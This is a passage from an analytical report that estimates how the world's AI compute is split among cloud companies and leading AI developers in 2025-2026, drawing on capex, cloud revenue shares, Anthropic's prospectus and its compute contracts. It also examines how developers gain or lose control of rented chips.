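A calculation from Nvidia's sales gives a similar result. If Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the 14 million H100e sold in 2025, as it did in the last quarter of that year, it sold about 9 million, and Meta's 13% share comes to 1.2 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because the 30% itself comes from analysts' estimates of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI also sketched a model based on capex alone, which put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 and Microsoft at 18%. The shares Epoch AI adopted were 13% and 21%.

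For 2026 the same method gives a much wider range. Meta plans to spend about $140 billion. If chips became 30% more cost-effective, in line with the historical trend, an H100e now costs about $15,400. If 30% of Meta's spending still goes to AI hardware, it adds 2.7 million H100e, or 8% of the 33 million the industry is likely to sell this year. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking. At that fraction Meta would add 5.9 million H100e, or 18%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since some servers have nothing to do with AI, but Meta doesn't publish the fraction it spends on AI hardware.

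The method has further problems when applied to other companies, most obviously because they spend different shares of their capex on buildings. The other 35% of Google's infrastructure spending goes to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years, and part of that money pays for space that will hold chips bought later. Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment, so a dollar of Oracle's capex should buy more compute than a dollar of Google's.

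Even so, Oracle's spending doesn't match the chips it installs. Oracle (2026) reported delivering more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers between the end of May and early September. At $50,000 each, those would cost $15 billion, about half of the $28.5 billion it spent in roughly the same period. Some of the rest presumably paid for equipment that was not yet running, and newer racks may also cost more per chip. Spending will also increasingly understate the chips in Oracle's data centres, because Oracle expects some customers to provide their own hardware and some suppliers to finance what they sell, and neither arrangement requires an immediate payment by Oracle.

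Spending unrelated to AI distorts Amazon's figures most. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Part of the AWS spending also pays for ordinary servers. Amazon therefore owns less AI compute than Google despite spending far more.

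Google also gets more compute per dollar by using its own chips. In 2025 it paid Broadcom about $12–13 billion for roughly 2 million TPUs, or about $6,000 per chip, while Nvidia's B300 sold for about $43,000. The average TPU that year was less powerful than a B300, and the $6,000 excludes servers and networking, but estimating Google's compute from its spending at Nvidia's prices would still greatly undercount it. Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025, less than Microsoft's $110 billion, but ended the year with the most AI compute.

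Leasing can cause the same chips to be counted twice in capex totals, or to be missing from the capex of the company that controls them. Suppose a neocloud buys chips for $10 billion, reports that as capex, and leases the chips to a hyperscaler. If the contract counts as a finance lease, the hyperscaler may report nearly the same amount, so the two companies' capex adds up to about $20 billion for $10 billion of chips. If it is an ordinary rental contract, the hyperscaler reports no capex for the chips, even though it controls them. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity, which suggests that its capex includes some leased capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by listing each chip under the company that owns or operates the cluster and leaving out the tenants.

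Some leases are not yet counted in any company's capex. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. For all these reasons, capex roughly shows who is buying more compute and how fast, but it is too imprecise to rank companies of similar size.

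### Shares of the cloud market

Analysts also publish market shares for cloud computing every quarter. This market includes storage, databases and ordinary processors as well as AI chips. The research firm Synergy Research Group put it at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). The table compares that count with Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and with a rival count by Omdia, reported in Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*.

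| | Synergy, third quarter of 2025 | Omdia, third quarter of 2025 | Synergy, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 32% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 11% | 16% |

In Synergy's 2026 list of smaller providers, Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The two firms' 2025 counts for the same company in the same quarter differ by up to three percentage points, about as much as Amazon's or Google's share changed over the following year.

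Cloud revenue is a poor guide to AI compute, mainly because only about a third of it comes from AI services. Amazon built its lead over many years of renting out ordinary computing and storage, and its 26% share of the cloud market doesn't show how much of its revenue now comes from AI. Neoclouds, which sell little besides AI services, had 5% of the whole market in early 2026, but Synergy's chief analyst said they had a "substantially larger share" of its AI segments (Computer Weekly, *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating*, 2026).

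Cloud revenue also leaves out the chips that companies keep for themselves. Meta has no share of the cloud market, yet it bought about an eighth of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. Google uses a large part of its fleet for search, advertising and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of the fleet.

The same chips can generate cloud revenue more than once. Anthropic sells access to its models, and rents most of the chips that run them from companies on the same list. When a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon, Synergy may be counting both payments for the use of one set of chips. Google Cloud's reported revenue of $30.7 billion for the quarter also includes sales of TPU systems to other data-centre operators, so it can rise when Google gives up ownership of compute. That revenue would be 18% of the market, but Synergy gives Google 16%,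 so Synergy presumably excludes some of it.

Revenue per chip also varies. A company that rents out bare machines earns less from each one than a company that sells software running on the same hardware. CoreWeave owned about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and had 2% of cloud revenue in late 2026. Google had 25% of the compute and 16% of the revenue.

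## How much the leading developers use

OpenAI probably used more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, but it had only about a ninth of the compute running worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five American developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) belong to larger ones. The table compares the median estimates for December 2025 with the three world totals: 20 million H100e sold, and 16 or 12 million running, depending on the deployment lag.

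| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of 20 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
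| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 31% | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI calculates each estimate many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs. The median is the middle result, and the interval holds the central 90%. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error, but Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI. Epoch AI has not yet estimated the compute of Chinese developers, or of the teams at Microsoft and Amazon that build those companies' own models.

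The best total to divide by is 16 million, which assumes a lag of one quarter. The total of 20 million is too large because the developers' figures cover only running chips. Epoch AI's models also use one quarter as their central value for the lag, within a range from half a quarter to two quarters.

The last column also overstates the developers' shares. It lowers the world total to allow for a longer lag but leaves the figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab unchanged, even though Epoch AI derives them from chip sales using the same lag. If chips took two quarters to enter service, Google would have had about 55% of its chips running instead of 69%, and Meta 62% instead of 74%. DeepMind would then have had about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab about 0.84 million, and the five developers together would have had 47% of the world total of 12 million. So they probably used less than half of the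 world's running compute even with the longer lag.

### From power and cloud bills to chips

The estimate of OpenAI's compute depends on what the company meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e.

OpenAI's cloud bill makes it unlikely that the company had only 1 million H100e. The bill rose from a reported $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, so if it grew smoothly, OpenAI was paying at a rate of about $24 billion a year by December. That is about $1.70 per H100e-hour for the 1.64 million H100e that Epoch AI derives from the bill, or about $2.80 for 1 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis found prices of roughly $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025, so the higher compute estimate fits the market much better.

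Anthropic's estimate has a weaker foundation, because Anthropic has not published its capacity. The main source is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about 52% of the power and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and Google TPUs drew the rest and supplied 977. Then

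1,377 MW × (52% × 754 + 48% × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e.

The mix of chip types makes little difference to the result. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers it from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Data on Anthropic's known sites support a total of about this size. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. An Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies knows how many.

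Anthropic's spending suggests that it has less compute than estimated. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, although the estimates give it 68% as much compute. One possible explanation is that its spending rose steeply late in the year, which can now be roughly checked against its share filing. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, so they were about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, or $9.7 billion a year. To run 1.19 million H100e on that budget, Anthropic would have needed to pay a little over 90 cents per H100e-hour, not much more than half of OpenAI's price.

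Such a low price is possible. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than an Nvidia GB200, which has a similar peak speed, and Trainium2 is also cheap. But cloud companies charge a margin, so Anthropic's compute was probably in the lower half of its interval.

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain, because SpaceX has disclosed the chips in its two Colossus data centres near Memphis. Those data centres had about 554,000 H100e running, and SpaceXAI probably had about 61,000 more at smaller sites and on rented clouds. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000.

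### How Google and Meta divide their fleets

To find DeepMind's part of Google's fleet, Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud. Cloud's half includes some of DeepMind's compute, since businesses that use Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, mostly buy it through Google Cloud. Epoch AI's central assumptions are that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half, and that DeepMind's models and research took 57% of the other half:

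| | Google Cloud | Google's own use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and models | 0.60 million H100e | 0.97 million |
| Everything else | 1.11 million | 0.74 million |

DeepMind's total is therefore about 46% of the running fleet, and Epoch AI's interval for that fraction runs from 32% to 67%.

The 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, and it sold more AI to businesses than Google did. So business use of Gemini probably needed well under 1 million of the 1.7 million H100e in Google Cloud.

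The evidence for the 57% is mostly financial. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in an expense category that it describes as mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development and had roughly 900,000 H100e for it. Google pays less for compute because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's margin. DeepMind could therefore have had about a million H100e for research, not counting the compute for the consumer Gemini apps.

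SemiAnalysis suggested that DeepMind's training used an even larger share, about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with what Google's finance chief said. If half of the compute went to Cloud and 40% to DeepMind's training, only 10% would remain for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else. Google earns about as much from advertising as Meta does, and Meta uses a great deal of AI compute to choose which ads to show.

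Outside Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta uses its compute mainly for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI attributes 52% of the running capacity to the lab and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity.

The 52% is a rough judgement. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 said that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips went to recommender systems, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of Meta's new compute that year to the lab. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capex would go to its core business, but capex also pays for things other than AI, so recommender systems could still get less than half of the AI spending. For example, if 70% of capex went to AI and the core business took 51% of the total, including all the non-AI spending, recommender systems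 would get 21% of capex, or 30% of the AI spending.

Meta spent heavily on hiring AI researchers later in 2025 and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". It had also signed large contracts to rent compute, but little of that capacity was running by December. CoreWeave's accounts for the following quarter imply that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate under their contract.

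### Models that run on other companies' clouds

Epoch AI estimates compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic when a cloud company sells access to their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. OpenAI does not pay for that compute, and Epoch AI leaves it out. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, and Epoch AI includes it. When Anthropic expanded its agreement with Amazon, it said some of the new capacity would serve Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models.

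No one has published the size of Microsoft's OpenAI operation. Epoch AI judged that it probably cost less to run in 2024 than OpenAI's own inference, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more than Microsoft's equivalents. Inference used about half of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, so if Microsoft's operation was still smaller than OpenAI's inference, it was less than half the size of the fleet. In May 2026 Epoch AI gave 25% of the fleet's size as a likely figure and 50% as the upper bound, but in September it described 25% as a high estimate.

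The estimate for Anthropic starts from the $360 million it reportedly paid cloud companies in 2025 as their share of revenue from Claude sold on their clouds. If this was half of the gross margin on those sales, and the margin was 40% to 80%, the payments were 20% to 40% of the sales, so the sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Less than half of Anthropic's compute served customers, so Claude on other companies' clouds used about 10% of the total.

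That fraction probably did not rise much in 2026, even though cloud companies seem to have sold a larger part of Anthropic's output. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If cloud companies made 30% of the sales, those sales would account for only about 8% of Anthropic's compute spending.

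The totals change more for OpenAI than for Anthropic:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a fraction of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Count other companies' clouds for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |
| Leave them out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 61% |

Counting Microsoft's chips would raise OpenAI's share of the world's running compute from 11% to 14%, and the five developers' combined share from 38% to 41%. It makes more sense to leave those chips out when measuring how much compute a developer can control, because OpenAI does not decide what they do. Since April 2026, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue they earn.

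### Growth since 2023

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The other developers also grew quickly in the second of those years, when the total compute sold worldwide rose 2.9-fold:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Share of all compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 H100e | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold | 6% to 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold | 6% to 8% |
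| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold | 3% to 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold | 4% to 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold | 3% in both years |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2-fold | 21% to 31% |

The five developers' combined share rose by about half in a single year, but the estimates for 2024 are much less certain. Epoch AI had no statement from Google on how it divided its compute that year, and calls its figure for DeepMind's part "a fairly unprincipled guess". If OpenAI's cloud bill is a better guide to its compute than its disclosed power, its compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, which would still be faster than the growth in the world's compute.

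### The end of 2026

Nobody has published a full set of estimates for the end of 2026, but the evidence is enough for rough ones. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then. If the added capacity supplies 1.21 million H100e per gigawatt, like Nvidia's GB200 systems, OpenAI will have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. An estimate from its spending is similar. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its spending grows smoothly from the 2025 figure, it would reach about $83 billion a year by December, enough to rent 5.6 million H100e at $1.70 per H100e-hour. About 42 million H100e will likely be running worldwide by then, so OpenAI's share would be 13% to 16%, up from 11% a year earlier.

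The same analysts also expected 5 to 6 gigawatts for Anthropic, which would mean at least 4.3 million H100e even if its chips were no more efficient than a year earlier. Anthropic's expenses suggest that this is too high. They were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and the company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost far more than its long-term contracts. Google is paying SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour under a contract that either side can end at short notice. At that price, $5 billion rents about 0.5 million H100e for a quarter. The other $4.9 billion, at $1 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, rents 1.5 to 2.2 million, for a total of about 2 to 2.7 million.

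Anthropic would then have averaged 2.0 to 2.7 million H100e over the quarter, or 7% to 9% of the roughly 29 million running worldwide at the time. Its share at the end of 2025 was 7%, so its compute may have grown little faster than the world's. To reach 4.3 million by December, it would have to add at least 60% in about four months. Microsoft and SpaceX were due to deliver more capacity in those months, so a reasonable range for December is 3 to 5 million, or 7% to 12% of the world's running compute.

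SpaceX has expanded very quickly but rents out much of its capacity to other developers. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, quotes a count that Elon Musk posted in September. It lists 780,000 chips running at the two Colossus sites, another 440,000 due by November and possibly 220,000 more in late December. The first two groups come to about 2.8 million H100e, five times the company's capacity a year earlier. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it is renting arrives in December. That would rent about 0.9 million H100e at the price Google pays for its own 0.3 million or so. SpaceXAI would be left with roughly 1.5 million, or about 4% of the world's running compute, the same share as in 2025. These figures depend on Musk's schedule and on Anthropic paying Google's price.

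There is little new evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google expected just over half of its compute to go to Cloud in 2026, almost the same split as the year before. The simplest assumption is that Google DeepMind still has about 10% and Meta Superintelligence Labs about 6%.

### What uses the rest

Some 10 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 did other work. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but the estimates for individual companies account for some of it:

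| Use | Running compute | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| The five developers | 6.1 million H100e | 38% |
| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | 0.8 million | 5% |
| Google's own products, apart from DeepMind's models | 0.7 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies | about 0.8 million | 5% |
| OpenAI models run by Microsoft | up to 0.4 million | up to 3% |
| Everyone and everything else | about 7 million | 44% |

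Most of the last group probably belongs to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Google and the neoclouds, which rent it to thousands of customers or use it themselves. Part of it runs models from smaller developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other companies use AI chips to generate images, video and speech, to control robots and to do biology research. Some chips will also have been idle at any given time.

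The developers cannot easily take over all of this compute, because much of it already earns money for someone else. Meta's advertising business, for example, brings in over $200 billion a year. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos, so it would risk losing revenue if it moved the chips that run those recommendations to other work.

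## How a developer commands chips it does not own

A developer can use other companies' chips by renting them, receiving them from a parent company, merging with a rival, or through a government order. These routes differ mainly in who can end the arrangement and how fast. An intruder can also run work on machines it has broken into, but the owners can usually shut it out once they notice, so hacking is unlikely to give anyone a large share of compute for long.

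### Renting, and paying for idle capacity

The best public record of the terms on which developers rent compute is the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before listing its shares, and amended on 10 November.

Anthropic's contracts with the big cloud companies are take-or-pay, meaning it pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. A commitment like this makes it easier for a cloud company to justify building a data centre, and in return the developer gets capacity that it probably couldn't find at short notice.

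Tom's Hardware compiled the contracts whose size Anthropic disclosed in October. Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, and the other names have appeared above.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | What could end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | A default |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payments depend on what arrives |
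| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | A serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | A serious breach by Microsoft, or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Late or unreliable capacity |
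| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, Lambda's failure to lease a site in time |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | A serious breach by AMD; no fixed amount |

The amounts cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor guide to how much compute each supplier provides. Tom's Hardware calculated that the five largest contracts with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once all the capacity is running. SpaceX would receive $37 billion of that, more than any other supplier, although its contract makes up only about 15% of the grand total. Anthropic would therefore depend most, by annual spending, on SpaceX, the supplier that can withdraw most easily.

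### Why the totals run from $518 billion to $901 billion

News reports published within six weeks of each other estimated Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion to $901 billion. Most of the difference comes from new contracts and from what each total includes.

The lowest figure, $518 billion, comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. It covered six partners, and about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Both numbers can be reproduced from the contracts. The four firm contracts, with Google ($111.1 billion at the time), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion), add up to $413.7 billion, or about 80% of the total. SpaceX's ceiling of $84.5 billion and AMD's $20 billion make up the rest.

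Between the draft and the October filing, several of these contracts grew and Anthropic disclosed new ones:

| | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | | $518 billion |
| Larger contracts with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | $53 billion | $571 billion |
| New contracts with Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | $657 billion |
| TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | $782–807 billion |

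The last line is the total that Tom's Hardware published. It combines minimum payments, ceilings and estimates, so it is closer to the most Anthropic might spend under the named deals than to what it owes. The four firm contracts had grown to $431 billion, about two-thirds of the $657 billion Anthropic had already signed for.

Other reports include different parts of this total. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, which leaves out the Broadcom leases, AMD and the later TPUs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reported over $600 billion in signed agreements, plus up to $150 billion under negotiation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added the later TPUs to $417 billion of agreements and got $542–567 billion.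 Her $417 billion is probably lower than the other counts because it leaves out money that Anthropic may never owe, such as most of the SpaceX ceiling.

The October filing left Anthropic's own total blank, and the company supplied it in November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. Part of the increase probably comes from Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and run data centres for Anthropic. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years for equipment under that programme, which Anthropic began signing for around the end of September.

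The most useful figure for estimating Anthropic's share of the world's compute is the $70.7 billion, out of the $900.9 billion, that is due in the year to September 2027. That is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, the range assumed above for its long-term contracts, it would rent 5.4 to 8.1 million H100e for a year. About 53 million are likely to be running worldwide halfway through that year, so Anthropic would have 10% to 15%. The true figure is probably towards the bottom of that range or below it, because some of the money will go to SpaceX at a much higher price. The $900.9 billion commitment is therefore compatible with a share not far above today's.

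### Leases for chips that have not arrived

Much of the compute Anthropic has signed for does not exist yet. Its signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute, rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). These leases add nothing to its current share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic records the expense only as the compute becomes available, so a late data centre would delay most of the cost along with the compute.

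Many of the leased TPUs legally belong to companies that exist only to own them. Banks and investors lend such a company money, and it buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. One such deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another of $63 billion on the day the prospectus came out. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), if Anthropic stops paying in the larger deal, the chips can be sold, and Broadcom covers any gap between the sale proceeds and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

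Anthropic controls these chips only as long as it keeps paying for them. A rating analyst quoted by UA.News thought TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips, because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Lenders would therefore have a reason to renegotiate with Anthropic before taking the chips, and if they did take them, Google would be an obvious next user.

The greater danger for Anthropic is that its customers have committed to little. Kahn points out that most pay by use and can leave with little or no notice, while much of what Anthropic owes is fixed for years. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that a company that bought compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold growth would go bankrupt. Each contract raises the revenue a developer needs to survive, which limits the share of compute it can command by signing more.

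### Colossus, and a landlord that can leave

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's data centres shows how fast a developer can gain rented compute and how fast it could lose it. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, and two weeks later it extended the deal to part of Colossus 2. SpaceX described the combined deal in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, as about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. After further agreements, Anthropic expects to pay $3.1 billion a month from December.

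Like other tenants, Anthropic decides what the rented chips run. SpaceX said in its filing that the customer keeps its models and data. Anthropic told investors that it treats compute as one shared resource for all its work. It has also built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different suppliers. It can presumably switch a rented chip from serving customers to research without the supplier's consent.

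Anthropic's right to the chips is guaranteed only for short periods. SpaceX wrote in June that after the first three months either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice, which would let SpaceX reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal short-term "because we might need the compute back" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). The later agreements have new lock-in periods that end in January and March 2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), those contracts could end as early as late April and late June of that year.

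If SpaceX gave ninety days' notice, Anthropic would have trouble replacing the capacity in time, because bringing newly bought chips into service takes about that long and other buyers will already have reserved most new chips by 2027. Losing the rental's roughly 0.9 million H100e would cut Anthropic's share of the world's running compute from 7–12% to 5–10%. If SpaceX kept the chips for its own models, its share would rise from about 4% to 6%.

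SpaceX also has a strong reason to keep renting to Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is about $5 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic said it spent on short-term capacity that quarter. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated in November, the rental would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

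### Landlords that are shareholders and rivals

Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, own part of it, resell its models and sell competing models of their own. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested $13 billion to $18 billion, depending on the count, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and it rents chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

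Their shares give them little direct say over what Anthropic does with its compute. Amazon can own at most 12% of the company, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat. After the listing, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

The cloud companies have more power as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first, and that they learn much about its business by serving it. Anthropic's contracts protect capacity it has already booked, but give it less protection when a supplier decides who gets the next data centre. That decision matters more in a market where most compute is less than a year old. A cloud company could slow a rival without breaking a contract by offering it less new capacity, or offering it later.

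But if Anthropic failed, the cloud companies would lose hundreds of billions of dollars of promised payments and the value of their shares in it, and Amazon would have to find a new use for Project Rainier. They also earn fees on the Claude services they sell, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. For now these interests probably outweigh the gain from holding back a competitor. That could change if one of them came to believe its own models were close to taking over large parts of the economy.

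Broadcom's position is different because it has no leading AI model of its own. It has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments through notes that can convert into shares. UA.News reports that the notes carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price. Under such terms, a supplier can gain a larger stake in a developer when the developer's revenue falls short.

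### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has postponed its share listing to 2027, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Most of what is known about its commitments comes from announcements, some much firmer than others. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) lists partnerships with Oracle ($300 billion over five years), Nvidia (10 gigawatts) and AMD (6 gigawatts).

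The Oracle deal averages $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion or so that OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026, so most of the payments must come later. The Nvidia deal was a letter of intent, a plan that neither side is obliged to complete. AMD offered OpenAI the right to receive AMD shares as OpenAI installs the chips, in effect returning part of the price.

The totals have also changed a great deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or roughly $175 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. The lower annual figure suggests that OpenAI could delay or drop part of what it had announced. The newest large arrangement is Broadcom's 20-gigawatt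 financing plan for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even half of it would be more than five times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

### If Alphabet gave DeepMind every chip

Google DeepMind needs no contract to get more compute, since Alphabet can simply reassign the chips it owns. Alphabet could raise DeepMind's part of the running fleet, 46% at the end of 2025, in two steps with very different costs:

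| | DeepMind's compute | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 1.58 million H100e | 10% |
| After taking over the chips behind Google's other products | 2.31 million | 14% |
| After also taking over Google Cloud's other customers' chips | 3.42 million | 21% |

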